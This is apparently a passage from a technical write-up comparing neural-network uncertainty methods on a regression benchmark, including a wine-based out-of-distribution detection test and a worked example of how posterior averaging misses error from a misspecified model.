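| Method | Change in correlation with correct uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.10 |
| Laplace with a GP prior on the function | +0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.01 |
| Ensemble trained on subsets of the data | −0.03 |
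| SWAG | −0.08 |

The two Laplace methods fit a Gaussian posterior to the last layer's weights and keep the other layers fixed, so their error bars depend directly on one network's features. Both methods improved more at tracking $v(x)$ on tasks where distance preservation rose more, even after allowing for changes in accuracy. That is fairly good evidence for the proposed mechanism, though spectral normalisation also reduced their prediction errors by more than half, which would itself improve the scores. Two other single-network methods improved by about as much, but distance preservation did not explain their improvement.

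Methods that average over many networks or dropout patterns gained nothing from the distance-preserving constraint. Their uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions, and constraining every network in the same way does not necessarily make the predictions disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

Deeper networks without the constraint preserved distances worse, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between depth and preservation. The theoretical bound also weakens with depth, but it applies only to constrained networks, so it does not explain this result. Wizgall and colleagues used only balanced training data, so the gains may differ where data are missing.

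### Red wine, white wine and the width of an error bar

For one of the datasets, they compared the benchmark with a detection test. They trained every method on white wines and scored how well its epistemic uncertainty separated red wines from unseen white ones. They then repeated the test on a subset of red and white wines, about 134 of each, that were equally far from the training data, so distance was of little help in telling them apart. The table gives the AUROC for both versions.

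| Source of the uncertainty score | All wines | Equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| SWAG | 0.910 | 0.488 |
| DKL | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Variance of the reference posterior (GP prior only) | 0.986 | 0.643 |
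| Classifier trained on the labels red and white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, the best methods only matched a simple distance formula that uses no predictions. The detection ranking agreed well with the benchmark ranking on this set, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation dropped to 0.28 at equal distances.

The variance of the reference posterior shows why the two tests differ. At equal distances, it separates red wines from white with an AUROC of only 0.643, so a model with exactly the right error bars would score slightly below the deep ensemble and far below the classifier. A detector should flag a red wine whose chemistry is easy to recognise, but the function's value at that input can be nearly as certain as at a white wine, in which case the correct error bar is hardly wider.

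Although the ensemble had a good detection score, its uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true variance among inputs at similar distances from the training data, compared with 0.90 for VLGP, 0.84 for the exact GP and 0.76 for SNGP. But SNGP's uncertainty was lower for the matched red wines than for the white ones, even though the red wines' true variance was 36% higher. These results come from one pair of datasets and a small matched sample, so the order of the methods may differ on other data.

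AUROC and rank correlation, like the selection rule in active learning, would not change if every error bar were ten times too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the function's true value 95% of the time would then contain it only about 16% of the time. The benchmark's main results therefore show which methods rank inputs well by uncertainty, but give little evidence of whether their intervals are wide enough.

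An earlier version of the benchmark, with functions drawn only from GPs, did test the scale. Many methods got it wrong, usually by underestimating epistemic uncertainty. Evidential regression, in which a network outputs its uncertainty, had the best scale among the neural networks, but in the later version it was one of the two worst methods at ranking inputs.

### Why averaging cannot repair a wrong model

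Averaging over the weights estimates how much the plausible weight settings of one model disagree. At best this recovers $v(x)$, and only if the model's prior and noise assumptions are right. It leaves out the deployment gap, because a mistake that every sampled setting shares causes no disagreement. Wizgall and colleagues found that the uncertainties from most of the methods followed the posterior variance more closely than the full $U(x)$.

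A small example shows how much uncertainty a posterior can miss. Suppose the true function is $x^2$, and a model that contains only straight lines is fitted to 1,000 measurements spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior is concentrated around a nearly horizontal line at a height of 1/3. At $x=2$, the exact average over all plausible lines predicts 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.011, but the true value is 4, more than 300 standard deviations away. A longer HMC run would not correct the error, because it would only approximate the same average more precisely.

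In this example the mistake would be visible in the training data, because the line misses the function by up to 0.67 while the noise is only 0.1. A deep kernel is flexible enough to fit the curve between −1 and 1, so it would not leave such large errors. Its prediction at $x=2$ depends on how the prior over weights and the kernel extend the curve, and only a measurement near $x=2$ could show whether they extend it correctly.
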